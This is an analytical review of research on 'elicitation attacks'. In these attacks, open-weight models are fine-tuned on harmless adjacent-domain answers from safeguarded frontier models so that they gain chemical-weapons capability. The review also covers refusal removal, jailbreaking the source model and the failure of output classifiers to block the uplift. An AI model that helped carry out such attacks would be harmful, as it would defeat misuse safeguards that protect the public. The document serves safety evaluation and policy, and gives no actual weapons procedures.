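# Does the threat from fine-tuning open-weight models on safeguarded frontier outputs grow over time?

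## Fine-tuning on safeguarded outputs, and three ways the threat could grow

Companies release large language models in two main ways. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers send text to it and get text back. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, or weights (the numbers that turn an input into an output), so anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama models are examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, points out that nobody can recall weights once they are public. The most capable current models, known as frontier models, are mostly closed.

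Developers fit their models with safeguards against misuse. In refusal training, which happens before release, the developer trains the model to turn down requests for help with, say, a weapon or a computer break-in. An output classifier is a second program that reads what the model has written and blocks it if it looks dangerous, and developers often put a similar filter on incoming requests. These measures stop much of the misuse of closed models, though attackers still get past them. They are much weaker on open-weight models, because a user who controls the machine can leave the classifier off and undo the refusals with further training. A determined user of an open-weight model is therefore limited mainly by how good the model is at the task.

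Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples, usually pairs of a request and a good answer. This adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write answers of that kind. When another model wrote the answers, the technique is called distillation. The source model (many papers call it the teacher) supplies the answers, and the student trains on them.

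Distillation is ordinary engineering. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that Google researchers developed the original form in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and that Google now distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academics distil commercial models too, and companies mostly tolerate it if the result does not compete with their products. A developer working on its own model can train the student on the source model's internal activations or its full table of probabilities for the next word, while an outsider normally has only the finished text. That text is still very useful, because the outsider chooses the prompts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington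 think tank, notes that developers who want to catch up with a rival can target particular abilities through the choice and volume of prompts.

An elicitation attack uses a frontier model's harmless answers to make an open-weight model better at a harmful task. The term comes from *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026). The frontier model has the skill for the harmful task but refuses to help, while the open-weight model, with its refusals removed, will try but does the task badly. The attacker therefore questions the frontier model about an adjacent domain, meaning a harmless subject close enough to the harmful one that skill in the first carries over to the second. The attacker then fine-tunes the open-weight model on the answers, which contain no examples of the harmful task. The safeguards don't block these exchanges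 because no single request or answer is dangerous. In the paper's chemistry experiment, the attack closed about 40% of the gap between the open-weight model and the frontier model.

Uplift is the improvement over a stated baseline, here the same student before fine-tuning. It is expected because much of the skill needed for a harmful technical task is general competence in the field, and training data cannot teach that competence without also enabling its harmful uses. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* likewise raises the concern that a student trained on many benign answers about coding and defensive security may pick up skills that also help an attacker, and that it does not inherit the source model's safeguards.

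### Other routes to misuse

Jailbreaking is the most familiar way to misuse a safeguarded model. The attacker writes a prompt that gets the model to produce the harmful answer itself, despite its training. A classifier can look for that answer, and the developer can train the next version against prompts that worked. Developers need such examples of failure before they can train against them, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the contest as a game of cat and mouse. An elicitation attack gives them no such examples, because each request is one that the developer would normally be happy for the model to answer, and the model answers it well.

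*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies a more closely related attack. It too keeps the frontier model's answers harmless, but it divides the work at the time of use. The frontier model does the hard, innocent part of a task, and a weaker open-weight model does the easy, malicious part. On a test of writing code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither managed much more than 3% alone. This attacker needs the frontier model again for every new task, and the provider can close the account. After an elicitation attack, the skill is in the student's weights, so the attacker no longer needs the frontier model.

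Jones and colleagues predicted that their attack would grow more effective as both the frontier model and the weak model improved. Their results support this better for the weak model than for the frontier model. With Llama 2 70B as the weak model, moving from the smallest Claude 3 model to the largest, Opus, raised the success rate from 39.0% to 42.7%. Each figure has a margin of nearly three points either way, so the rise could be noise. Changing the weak model made a far bigger difference, as Llama 2 13B reached only 4% when paired with Opus. Llama 2 7B, which is smaller still, reached 10%, so size alone does not explain the difference. GPT-4 graded the code and a language model wrote the test questions, which is a further reason for caution about small differences. The claim that stronger models make the threat worse needs separate evidence for the frontier model and for the weak model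 that the attacker controls.

Commercial copying, in which a company trains on a rival's outputs to build a competing product, overlaps with the elicitation attack in technique and even more in vocabulary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three laboratories of such copying. CNAS reserves "adversarial distillation" for unauthorised extraction at scale that benefits a foreign adversary. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, uses the phrase for covert copying by malicious actors more generally, and its main concern is that the student model gains the capabilities without the safety measures. The copied company's objection depends mostly on who did the copying and whether the terms of service allowed it, whereas an elicitation attack is defined by the harmful task the model is ultimately used for.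 A small group with a few thousand innocuous answers could carry one out without competing with anybody, and a commercial copier could produce the same dangerous student model without intending to.

Neither activity amounts to stealing the model. Toner stresses that distillation can only be one part of a larger training process and cannot reproduce a whole model. The student model keeps its own weights and limitations but gains some of the original model's skill, and the disagreement is over how much.

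### Measuring the gain

Kaunismaa and colleagues report their results as performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}$$

Here *m* is whatever score the experimenters use for the harmful task. *W* is the weak student model before fine-tuning, and *F* is the same model after fine-tuning. *S* is the strong reference model, which has to answer without refusals because a model that declines every question would score nothing and leave no gap to measure. The numerator is the uplift, and the denominator is the uplift the student would need to match the reference.

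Suppose the untuned student scores 30 out of 100, the reference model scores 80 and the fine-tuned student scores 50. The uplift is 20 points and the original gap was 50, so PGR is 20/50, or 40%. PGR is 0% if fine-tuning hasn't changed the student's score and 100% if the student has caught up with the reference. It can be negative if bad training data makes the student worse, and it exceeds 100% if the student overtakes the reference.

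Results on several tasks are usually summarized by the average of their PGRs, written APGR. This can mislead because it gives every task equal weight, however small its gap. For example, if the student goes from 20 to 30 on a task where the reference scores 70, and from 60 to 65 on a task where the reference scores 65, the PGRs are 20% and 100%, so APGR is 60%. But across both tasks the student has gained only 15 of the 55 points that separated it from the reference, or 27%.

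PGR comes from research on a different problem, how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for that situation, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023) had a weak model label examples and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels. PGR measured how much of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct labels was recovered. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% with an improved training method.

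In that study the student was the stronger model, but in an elicitation attack it is the weaker one, which changes what a high PGR could mean. Burns and colleagues could reasonably suppose that the strong model already had the relevant knowledge and that the labels only had to elicit it. Their ceiling was the same strong model with better training. Kaunismaa and colleagues also call their attack elicitation, but their ceiling is a different model, and they describe the aim as transferring scientific capability from source to student. If fine-tuning mostly brings out what the student absorbed in its original training, a better source model should soon stop helping, and the threat will grow as open-weight models improve. If fine-tuning instead transfers knowledge, each new frontier model gives the attacker more to take. Probably both happen, in proportions that vary by task, and a PGR alone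 isn't enough to tell them apart.

### Three things that can grow

"The threat grows" could mean that any of three quantities increases. The first is the absolute capability of the tuned student, *m(F)*, which measures how good the best model an attacker can end up with is. The second is the uplift, *m(F)* − *m(W)*, which measures how much better that model is than the one the attacker could have downloaded anyway. The third is the share of the gap to the current frontier that fine-tuning closes, which is PGR with the newest frontier model as *S*. People easily confuse the three because they describe the same result in a single experiment at a single date. Over time they can diverge, as further invented scores show.

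| | Untuned student | Current frontier | Tuned student | Uplift | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 20 | 60 | 36 | 16 | 40% |
| Year two, both kinds of model improve | 40 | 80 | 56 | 16 | 40% |
| Year two, only the frontier improves | 20 | 80 | 38 | 18 | 30% |
| Year two, only open-weight models improve | 40 | 60 | 48 | 8 | 40% |

In the first version of year two, every score is 20 points higher. The uplift and the share of the gap are unchanged, so the threat is flat by either measure. But the attacker's model has risen from 36 to 56, so if a task is feasible at a score of 50, the attacker gains the ability to do it in year two.

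If a harm has a fixed level of difficulty, keeping open-weight models a constant distance behind the frontier gives no protection once the frontier is far enough past that level. Making a given chemical, for example, does not get harder when a better model comes out. Relative position does matter for some other harms. Defenders of computer systems can use the frontier model to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker with a worse model finds them. Kaunismaa and colleagues note in their conclusion that if a frontier model far exceeds a dangerous threshold, fine-tuning on its outputs could take an open-weight model over the same threshold. With an untuned student at 20, a threshold of 50 and a constant PGR of 40%, the source model would have to reach 95 for this to happen. That assumes the student keeps recovering the same share of the gap as the source improves, which is an empirical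 question and far from certain.

Uplift still matters because it is the right quantity for deciding how much of the danger to attribute to the source model's outputs. In the bottom row of the table, the attacker's model is better than in year one, but the uplift has halved, and most of the improvement came from the open-weight release itself. The term for this kind of comparison in policy discussions is marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small marginal risks from successive releases can add up to a large total, so the situation can steadily worsen even if the uplift each year is modest.

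A constant uplift can also be expressed as time. If untuned open-weight models gain 20 points a year, as in the first version of year two, they will reach the threshold of 50 a year and a half after the starting point. A 16-point uplift brings that date forward by 0.8 years, or nearly ten months. If open-weight models improved faster, the same uplift would bring the date forward by less.

This arithmetic assumes that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale, which may not hold for scores on harmful tasks. Going from 20 to 36 might mean fewer obvious blunders, while going from 40 to 56 might mean the difference between a procedure that fails and one that works. Stretching or squeezing parts of the scale changes both uplift and PGR, but not whether the tuned student has passed a given threshold. Absolute capability is therefore the least sensitive of the three to how the scale is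 drawn, though someone still has to find out where the threshold lies.

Whether APGR rises or falls over time can depend on the choice of *S*. When Kaunismaa and colleagues compare source models of different ages, they keep the student fixed and always use Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reference. Only *m(F)* can change, so a higher APGR means more absolute capability and more uplift, but it doesn't measure the distance to the newest model. In the table's third row, the tuned student's score of 38 is 30% of the way to the current frontier, down from 40%. Measured against the frontier model of year one, the same score is 45% of the way, and the trend is upward.

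## The chemistry experiment: how the uplift was measured

Much of the direct evidence that elicitation attacks work comes from a single experiment. Kaunismaa and colleagues published it in January 2026 and presented it as a poster at that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The team worked at Anthropic, the data company Scale AI and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They wanted to know how much better a student model becomes at giving instructions for chemical weapons. Nobody was going to try the instructions out, so a large part of the paper is about how to grade them without testing them, and how far the results can be trusted depends mostly on the graders.

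### Tasks, models and training data

The eight test tasks come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of output classifiers. Each requires detailed instructions for some part of producing or handling a chemical weapon. Kaunismaa and colleagues chose this subject because Anthropic had built a safeguard specifically to block these tasks, and because one small mistake can ruin a chemical procedure, so a model can't do well with vaguely correct instructions. Two tasks fit this description less well, since one is mostly about laboratory safety and another, according to an appendix, is mainly about a biological weapon. With only eight tasks, a 40-point change in PGR on one of them moves the average by five points.

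The four students were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters). All were versions without refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was both the default source of training data and the reference that defines 100% on the PGR scale. The team had to jailbreak it to get reference answers. They tested the jailbreak on harmless chemistry questions to check that it didn't make the answers worse, and it made them slightly better.

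The training data consisted of about 5,000 questions about making harmless organic chemicals and Claude's answers to them, totaling 9.7 million tokens (words or parts of words). The team had Claude rate each chemical for its potential use in weapons and dropped those with high ratings. An attacker would have no reason to apply this filter, but it makes it more likely that any uplift comes from harmless material, provided Claude's ratings are accurate.

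The team then computed PGR for each task and averaged the results. They left out any task on which the reference did not beat the untuned student by at least four standard errors. This strict threshold removes the worst of the distortion that small gaps cause in APGR. However, an average may cover fewer than eight tasks, and the tasks may differ between students.

### Two ways to grade an answer

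In this experiment, a rubric is a list of technical keywords. *Constitutional Classifiers* introduced the method, which is to collect many good answers to a task from a version of Claude without refusal training and note which details recur, such as temperatures, pressures and ingredients. The grade is the share of those details that a new answer contains. This grading takes little effort and is repeatable, but an answer can get full marks with its steps in an impossible order. It also penalizes a trivial mistake as heavily as one that ruins the procedure.

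Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore developed the anchored comparison. For each task they select ten strong answers, five from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and five from DeepSeek-R1, to serve as fixed reference points, or anchors. A language model identifies three or four subgoals that the anchors have in common and gives each a weight. Then a judge model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the answer under test beside one of the anchors, in random order. It argues through the technical differences for each subgoal and gives both answers a mark from 1 to 5. The score is

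$$\text{score} = 4 + (\text{mark of tested answer} - \text{mark of anchor}),$$

averaged over subgoals, anchors and repeated runs of the judge. If the tested answer gets a 2 and the anchor a 4, the score is 2. The scale runs from 0 to 8, and 4 means parity with the anchors. Parity is hard to reach, because the team picked the anchors over several rounds of selection and sometimes assembled them from the best parts of several answers.

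The anchors don't have to be correct, since every model is compared against the same ones. An answer that avoids an anchor's mistake can score higher than the anchor, but it would lose points under a rubric built from the same mistaken answers.

The judge's results vary between runs. When the team reran it on the same pairs of answers, 77% of its individual points matched a point from another run in some way. Agreement was lower when the two answers were of similar quality, at about 60% for two answers by Claude. Averaging over runs removes most of this noise, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time.

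### Checking the graders

Chemists with expertise in chemical weapons, supplied by the data-labelling company Surge AI, compared 120 pairs of answers, 30 on each of four synthesis tasks. The answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and the fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B. For each pair, a chemist decided which answer would be more useful to a novice, and by how much. As a baseline for the two graders, the team also tested a rule that always prefers the longer answer.

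| Check | Anchored comparison | Rubric | Prefer the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the same answer as the expert | 88% | 75% | 72% |
| Rank correlation with the expert's strength of preference (1 is perfect) | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Catches a planted mistake | 50.9% | 10.5% | |

The rubric agreed with the chemists more often than a coin toss would (50%), but hardly more often than a comparison of the answers' lengths in characters. With 120 pairs, the three-point difference between the rubric and length could easily be chance. The rubric was worse than length alone at predicting how strongly the chemists preferred one answer.

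The anchored comparison's 88% is a good result, but the judge had an easier task in the trial than in the main experiment. In the trial, it compared the two answers directly. In the main experiment, it compares the tuned and untuned students separately with the anchors, and the uplift is the difference between the two averages. The chemists were also thinking of a novice, while the judge's instructions describe a reader with years of laboratory experience. Only 18 of the 120 pairs set the fine-tuned student against the untuned one, which is the comparison that matters for uplift. Kaunismaa and colleagues report how often the chemists agreed with the grader, but not how often they preferred the tuned student, which would have been a small but direct human measurement of the effect.

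The team revised the judge's instructions after the trial, partly in response to the chemists' comments, and then scored the revised version on the same pairs. This could have inflated the agreement, but the original version had already reached 87%, so it probably matters little.

The chemists also read the judge's written reasoning and gave 72% of these transcripts at least four out of five. They found that the judge caught most of the errors they had identified themselves, but that it sometimes got numbers wrong and, once it had decided one answer was better, made charitable assumptions in that answer's favour.

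For the planted mistakes, GPT-4.1 inserted errors, ranging from blatant to fairly subtle, into good answers by Claude. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught about half, and the next best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught only about a third. Gemini caught only 72.6% of the most blatant errors, which were meant to be somewhat absurd. If missed errors were spread evenly over all the models' answers, they would mostly add noise. But if a student learned to avoid blatant errors and still made as many subtle ones as before, the judge would overestimate its improvement.

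As a further check, the team graded published, expert-vetted procedures for harmless chemistry as though a model had written them. The procedures scored 4.6 by anchored comparison, against 2.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.8 for Llama 3.3 70B, which is the right order. But Claude's answers contained 82% of the rubrics' keywords, while the published procedures contained only about 40%, no more than Llama's answers did. The team notes that these research-level problems were probably much harder for models than the weapons tasks, so the check likely makes rubrics look worse than they are. The bias is still relevant to the main experiment, because a rubric built from Claude's answers partly measures resemblance to Claude, and fine-tuning on those answers could increase the resemblance without improving the chemistry.

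### Results for the four students

Fine-tuning on Claude's harmless answers closed 38.8% of the gap for Llama 3.3 70B and 24.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, as measured by anchored comparison. Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B fell in between. Measured by rubric, the figures were 61.5% for Llama 3.3 70B and 34.2% for Gemma 2 27B. The anchored figures deserve more weight because that grader agrees better with chemists and the rubrics are probably biased towards Claude's vocabulary.

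The error bars on these averages measure how much a model's answers to the same task vary. In a similar run with Llama 3.3 70B, the standard error was 3.6 points. The error bars don't include the uncertainty from having only eight tasks, so they can't show how well the attack would do on a new task.

The percentages don't quite establish that bigger students learn more from the same data, because each is a share of a different gap. Suppose, with invented scores, that the reference scores 4, the small student starts at 1 and the large one starts at 2. Closing 24.7% of a three-point gap is an uplift of 0.74 points, and closing 38.8% of a two-point gap is an uplift of 0.78, which is almost the same. The large student still ends up far ahead, at 2.78 against 1.74, mostly because it started ahead. The four students also come from three developers and differ in much besides size, and Llama 3.3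 70B gained more than the slightly larger Qwen 2.5 72B. The evidence that the attacker's choice of student matters is fairly good, but four models are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of the other differences.

The uplift was modest in absolute terms. In discussing answer length, Kaunismaa and colleagues equate 0.14 points on the eight-point scale with about 11% of uplift. That implies a gap of around 1.3 points between student and reference, so closing 38.8% of it would raise the score by about half a point. On 20 harmless but difficult chemistry tasks, fine-tuning raised the same model's score from 0.81 to 1.41, closing roughly 30% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a similar share to that on the weapons tasks. This fits the idea that the student got better at this kind of chemistry in general, including the harmful tasks.

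The team also tried the attack on the classifier-guarded system from *Constitutional Classifiers*, and the classifier did not prevent the uplift. The system refused 99.92% of the ordinary harmless chemistry questions, so the team could not produce the usual dataset. Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on a different set of 4,035 harmless examples from the guarded system reached an APGR of 49.0%, compared with 47.2% for the usual kind of dataset from an unguarded Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

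### Other explanations for the gain

Length is the most obvious one. Both graders tend to give higher scores to longer answers, which have room for more detail and keywords. On one task, Llama 3.3 70B wrote about 4,000 characters by default and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 8,000. The team estimates that if fine-tuning had done nothing but double the length of Llama's answers, this could have looked like 44% uplift, which is more than the main result. They therefore adjusted the instructions to each model until its answers averaged about 6,200 characters, and discarded answers more than 1,000 characters above or below that target. They also controlled the length of the training answers, since a fine-tuned model tends to write answers about as long as those it was trained on. These controls cover the main results but not the experiment on dataset size, and a further test, described below, left out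 the length filter.

Another possibility is that removing a model's refusals damages it and fine-tuning just repairs the damage. On the 20 harmless tasks, the original Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.87 and the version without refusals scored 0.81. This drop of 0.06 points is a tenth of what fine-tuning added.

Training might also help by itself, for instance by giving the student practice at writing long procedures. To test this, the team trained each student on questions and answers it had written itself. The students gained little or nothing, and some got slightly worse. The uplift therefore came from something in Claude's answers that the students' own answers lacked.

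The remaining baseline tests whether an attacker could skip the frontier model and use public information. The team trained the students on 14 million tokens from free high-school and undergraduate chemistry textbooks, and Llama 3.3 70B recovered −4.6% of the gap. To check whether the textbook format was the problem, the team rewrote the material as about 7,000 question-and-answer pairs and trained again. The result was −1.7%, with a standard error of 2.7 points, so the format didn't explain the failure.

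The baselines do not fully support the conclusion by Kaunismaa and colleagues that public data is not sufficient and that frontier models may be uniquely useful for this attack. Textbooks mostly explain principles, while Claude's answers were complete procedures, so the comparison varies the kind of text as well as its author. The team also never used a strong open-weight model as the source of the training answers. On the harmless research-level problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.9 by anchored comparison, well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2.6. R1's answers were among the anchors, which may have raised its score, but so were Claude's. By this measure, an open-weight model was already better at difficult chemistry than the safeguarded model the experiment uses as its ceiling. R1 is much larger than the four students and much harder to run, so an attacker could still benefit from improving a small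 model. But the experiment measures what Claude's outputs add to particular students, which can be much more than they add to the best model an attacker could already download.

### Did the student learn new chemistry?

The experiment offers mixed evidence on whether fine-tuning gave the student new knowledge or only brought out what it already had.

For four synthesis tasks, the team checked how often Llama 3.3 70B named a correct overall sequence of reactions, before and after fine-tuning. The rate rose from 0% to 11% on one task, fell from 23% to 0% on another, went from 16% to 17% on a third, and stayed at 100% on the fourth. The team emphasises the rise because it suggests that harmless training data can teach a model a harmful fact. With 40 answers per task, however, 11% is only about four answers, so the rise could be chance. The fall, from about nine answers to none, is harder to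 attribute to chance. The list of correct sequences also came from highly rated model answers, not from chemists. And a model that never states a fact in 40 answers may still have learned it already and need only slight prompting or training to state it.

The team then gave the model the correct sequence as part of the question. The fine-tuned student generally gained at least as much from it as the untuned student, and gained much more on two of the tasks. It seems to have become better at turning a known plan into a detailed procedure, whether or not it had learned any new plans. The results by task also suggest this, since the attack produced its smallest gains mostly on the synthesis tasks, where knowing the right sequence matters most.

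Some of the gain needs no training. With a few of Claude's harmless answers in the prompt as examples, Llama 3.3 70B recovered between 15% and 18% of the gap. Three examples worked about as well as 50. The comparison with fine-tuning isn't exact, because the team didn't filter these answers for length and built the set of examples differently. But a handful of harmless examples can hardly contain the facts needed for eight unrelated weapons tasks, so their effect must come largely from showing the student what a thorough answer looks like. That would account for under half of the 38.8%, and the rest would come from whatever the student learns by training on thousands of examples. Training on less closely related subjects helped much less, even though those answers were similar in length and format, which is evidence that the student isn't only imitating style.

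The student probably learned some facts, forgot others and became noticeably better at applying the knowledge it had. For weapons tasks that depend mainly on technique, that may be enough to make harmless outputs useful to an attacker. The effect is less clear where the obstacle is a specific piece of knowledge. In their conference slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues list this as an open question and give biology as an example of a more knowledge-heavy field.

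### From a score to a working procedure

No other group seems to have published a replication. An exact one would be difficult because Kaunismaa and colleagues withhold the tasks, the rubrics and some of the prompts for safety reasons. A replication with different tasks and a different judge would arguably be more informative, since it would test the two weakest parts of the design.

Nobody carried out any of the procedures. The scores are judgments of the text, and they may be far from proportional to the chance that a procedure works. Suppose, for illustration, that a procedure has ten critical steps, that errors in them are independent, and that any error makes the procedure fail. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time gets the whole procedure right 0.6% of the time (0.6 to the tenth power). At 80% per step, that rises to 11%, and at 95% to 60%. Going from 60% to 80% per step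 looks like a larger improvement on a step-by-step grade than going from 80% to 95%, but it adds only about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, compared with about 49. A fairly modest uplift could therefore matter a great deal for a strong student model but little for a weak one. Real procedures can also survive some errors, and a person following the instructions may notice some and add others, depending on their training, but neither grader measures these effects.

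## What happens when the source model improves

In the main chemistry experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the training answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues then repeated the attack with successive Anthropic and OpenAI models, each of which wrote questions and answers about the same set of harmless chemicals. They trained Llama 3.3 70B as the student each time and graded it on the same weapons tasks by anchored comparison. Within each company's models, the student did better with each newer source model. It reached an APGR of 71.1% when trained on answers from Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic released in May 2025.

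The table gives the paper's figures for three Anthropic sources. The Claude 3.6 Sonnet result comes from the test of the classifier-guarded system, where the team used that model as the unguarded comparison and built its dataset in the usual way. The last column converts each percentage into points on the eight-point grading scale, using the gap of about 1.3 points between the untuned student and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

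| Source model | Released | APGR | Approximate uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 38.8% | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 47.2% | 0.6 |
| Claude 4 Opus | May 2025 | 71.1% | 0.9 |

The uplift nearly doubled in eleven months. The team controlled the length of the answers in these runs, so the increase didn't come simply from the student learning to write more. Chance could explain the rise from 38.8% to 47.2%, but not the rise from 47.2% to 71.1%. If each figure has a standard error of about 3.6 points, as in a similar run, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 5. The first rise is then less than two standard errors, and the second is almost five. For these three models, the evidence of a trend comes mostly from Claude 4 Opus.

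Llama 3.3 70B did not change during this time. Meta published it in December 2024, when the best of these three sources was Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Less than six months later, an attacker with the same downloaded file could have recovered 71% of the gap instead of 47%, just by sending the questions to a newer model. Kaunismaa and colleagues stress in their conference slides that the attacker doesn't have to invent anything to get this improvement.

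This is a problem for safety testing, because a developer who tests an open-weight model before publishing it can only use the source models available at the time. The paper suggests that developers test for uplift before release and allow for later improvements in frontier models. But nobody knows how large that allowance should be, and if it is too small, the developer can't withdraw the model.

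### How a student can score above 100%

On one of the eight tasks, the student trained on Claude 4 Opus's answers recovered about 180% of the gap. This is possible because 100% is always Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, whichever model wrote the training data. The student must have beaten Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that task but could still have been well behind Claude 4 Opus. If the original gap was narrow, recovering 180% of it would be a modest uplift in points.

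The outlier explains only part of the rise in the average. If the average covers all eight tasks, the outlier contributed 22.5 of the 71.1 percentage points, and the other seven tasks averaged about 56%. Capping the outlier at 100% would lower the average to about 61%, still far above the 38.8% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's data.

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) gives a harmless example, in which very small student models, with under a billion parameters, were fine-tuned on summaries from two source models. One source was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and the other was not. On a checklist, the reasoning model's summaries scored 88.6 and the other model's scored 68.8. Their students scored 75.1 and 56.9, compared with about 56 for the untuned student.

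Fine-tuning on the weaker source's outputs thus barely improved the student, while the student trained on the stronger source's outputs outperformed the weaker source itself. That second student's PGR is about 150% when measured against the weaker source and 58% when measured against its own. Both figures are correct, but only the 58% shows how far the student still falls short of the model it was trained on.

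### Closing the gap to a moving frontier

The 38.8% figure measures the student's progress towards its source model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 71.1% figure, for which Claude 4 Opus was the source, also measures progress towards Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was nearly a year old by then.

Suppose the untuned student scores 1, the old frontier model 3 and the new one 5. If the student tuned on the old model's outputs has an APGR of 38.8% against the old model, it scores 1 + 0.388 × 2, or 1.78. If the student tuned on the new model's outputs has an APGR of 71.1%, also measured against the old model, it scores 2.42. But the gap between the untuned student and the new model is four points, and the second student has recovered only 1.42 of them, or 36%. The better source gave the attacker a clearly better model, but the student recovered a slightly smaller share of the gap to the frontier than before.

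The result depends on how much the frontier moved, which the example simply assumes. In general,

$$\text{share of new gap} = 71.1\% \times \frac{\text{old gap}}{\text{new gap}}$$

where both gaps start from the untuned student. The share stays at 38.8% if the new gap is 1.83 times the old one. If the frontier moved less than that, the student really did gain ground on it, and if it moved more, the student lost ground.

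On the paper's scale, 1.83 times the gap of 1.3 points is about 2.4 points, so Claude 4 Opus would have to score about 1.1 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the share to have stayed the same. The results that Kaunismaa and colleagues report aren't enough to tell whether it does. A lead of that size is plausible, since DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, had a slightly larger one on the harmless research-level problems, though those were different tasks.

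"Closing the gap" can therefore mean getting closer to an older frontier model or to the current one. The series is good evidence that in mid-2025 an attacker could bring an open-weight model most of the way to a frontier model from mid-2024, at least on these eight tasks and by this grader's judgment. It doesn't show that fine-tuning was bringing open-weight models any closer to the newest frontier models at the time.

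An attacker's model can improve a lot without ever catching up to the frontier. Suppose the untuned student scores 1, successive frontier models score 3, 5 and 7, and fine-tuning always recovers 38.8% of the gap between the untuned student and the latest source. The tuned student then scores 1.78, 2.55 and 3.33. It falls further behind its source each time, but by the third generation it has passed the first frontier model, which scored 3.

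The constant share is the weak assumption here, because a student may be unable to absorb a much stronger source's capabilities. The *capacity gap* is the finding that a source can become too strong for a given student, so that further strength stops helping or even hurts. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) cites several recent studies that report something similar. Llama 3.3 70B doesn't seem to have reached that point with Claude 4 Opus. If the share falls as the frontier advances, the student takes longer to pass a given threshold and may never pass it.

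### Harmful against harmless training data

Kaunismaa and colleagues tested how much an attacker loses by training on harmless answers instead of harmful ones. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce a dataset about harmless organic chemistry and, after jailbreaking it, another about chemical weapons. To keep test material out of the training data, they removed anything that mentioned the agents in the eight weapons tasks. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on the harmful data gave an APGR of 50.9%, compared with 33.7% for the harmless data.

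Harmless data was about two-thirds as effective as harmful data. The team made both datasets by the same method, which differed from the one in the main experiment, so the comparison is fairly clean. The 17-point difference is also too large to attribute to variation between answers, if the error on the harmful figure is similar to the 3.6 points on the harmless one.

This experiment measures only part of what safeguards do. The team uses the harmful dataset as a stand-in for what an attacker could get from a model without safeguards. But an attacker with access to such a model would have little reason to fine-tune anything. They could ask it for the instructions directly and get answers as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which define 100% on this scale. Even an attacker who wanted the skill in a model of their own would collect answers about the very agents that the team excluded. The 17 points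 are what an attacker loses by having to train on harmless data instead of related harmful data, so the full benefit of safeguards that work is probably much larger.

The comparison also does not show how well any particular safeguard works against elicitation attacks. When the team tested this directly, harmless data from a classifier-guarded source gave about the same uplift as harmless data from an unguarded one.

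Kaunismaa and colleagues argue that the capability of the source matters more than the difference between harmful and harmless data. Their evidence is that harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus (71.1%) beat harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (50.9%). However, these two runs differ in the source, the harmfulness of the data and the method of building the dataset. The table separates these three differences.

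| Source and method | Harmless data | Harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, alternative method | 33.7% | 50.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, main method | 38.8% | no result |
| Claude 4 Opus, main method | 71.1% | no result |

The claim still holds in a fairer comparison. Changing the source from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus adds 32.3 points with the main method and harmless data, while changing from harmless to harmful data adds 17.2 points with the alternative method and the same source. The choice of method seems to matter much less, since the two methods differ by only 5.1 points on harmless data from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could be noise.

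But the size of the source effect depends on which two models are compared. Going from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.6 Sonnet adds only 8.4 points, about half of what harmful data adds. Expressing the safeguard effect as time is more informative. APGR rose by 32.3 points in the eleven months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, or about three points a month. At that rate, losing the 17.2 points that harmful data adds sets the attacker back by roughly six months. This estimate is rough because it assumes a steady rise and rests on a single pair of models. It suggests that denying attackers harmful answers causes a useful but limited delay, if source models keep improving at the same pace and the student model keeps benefiting.

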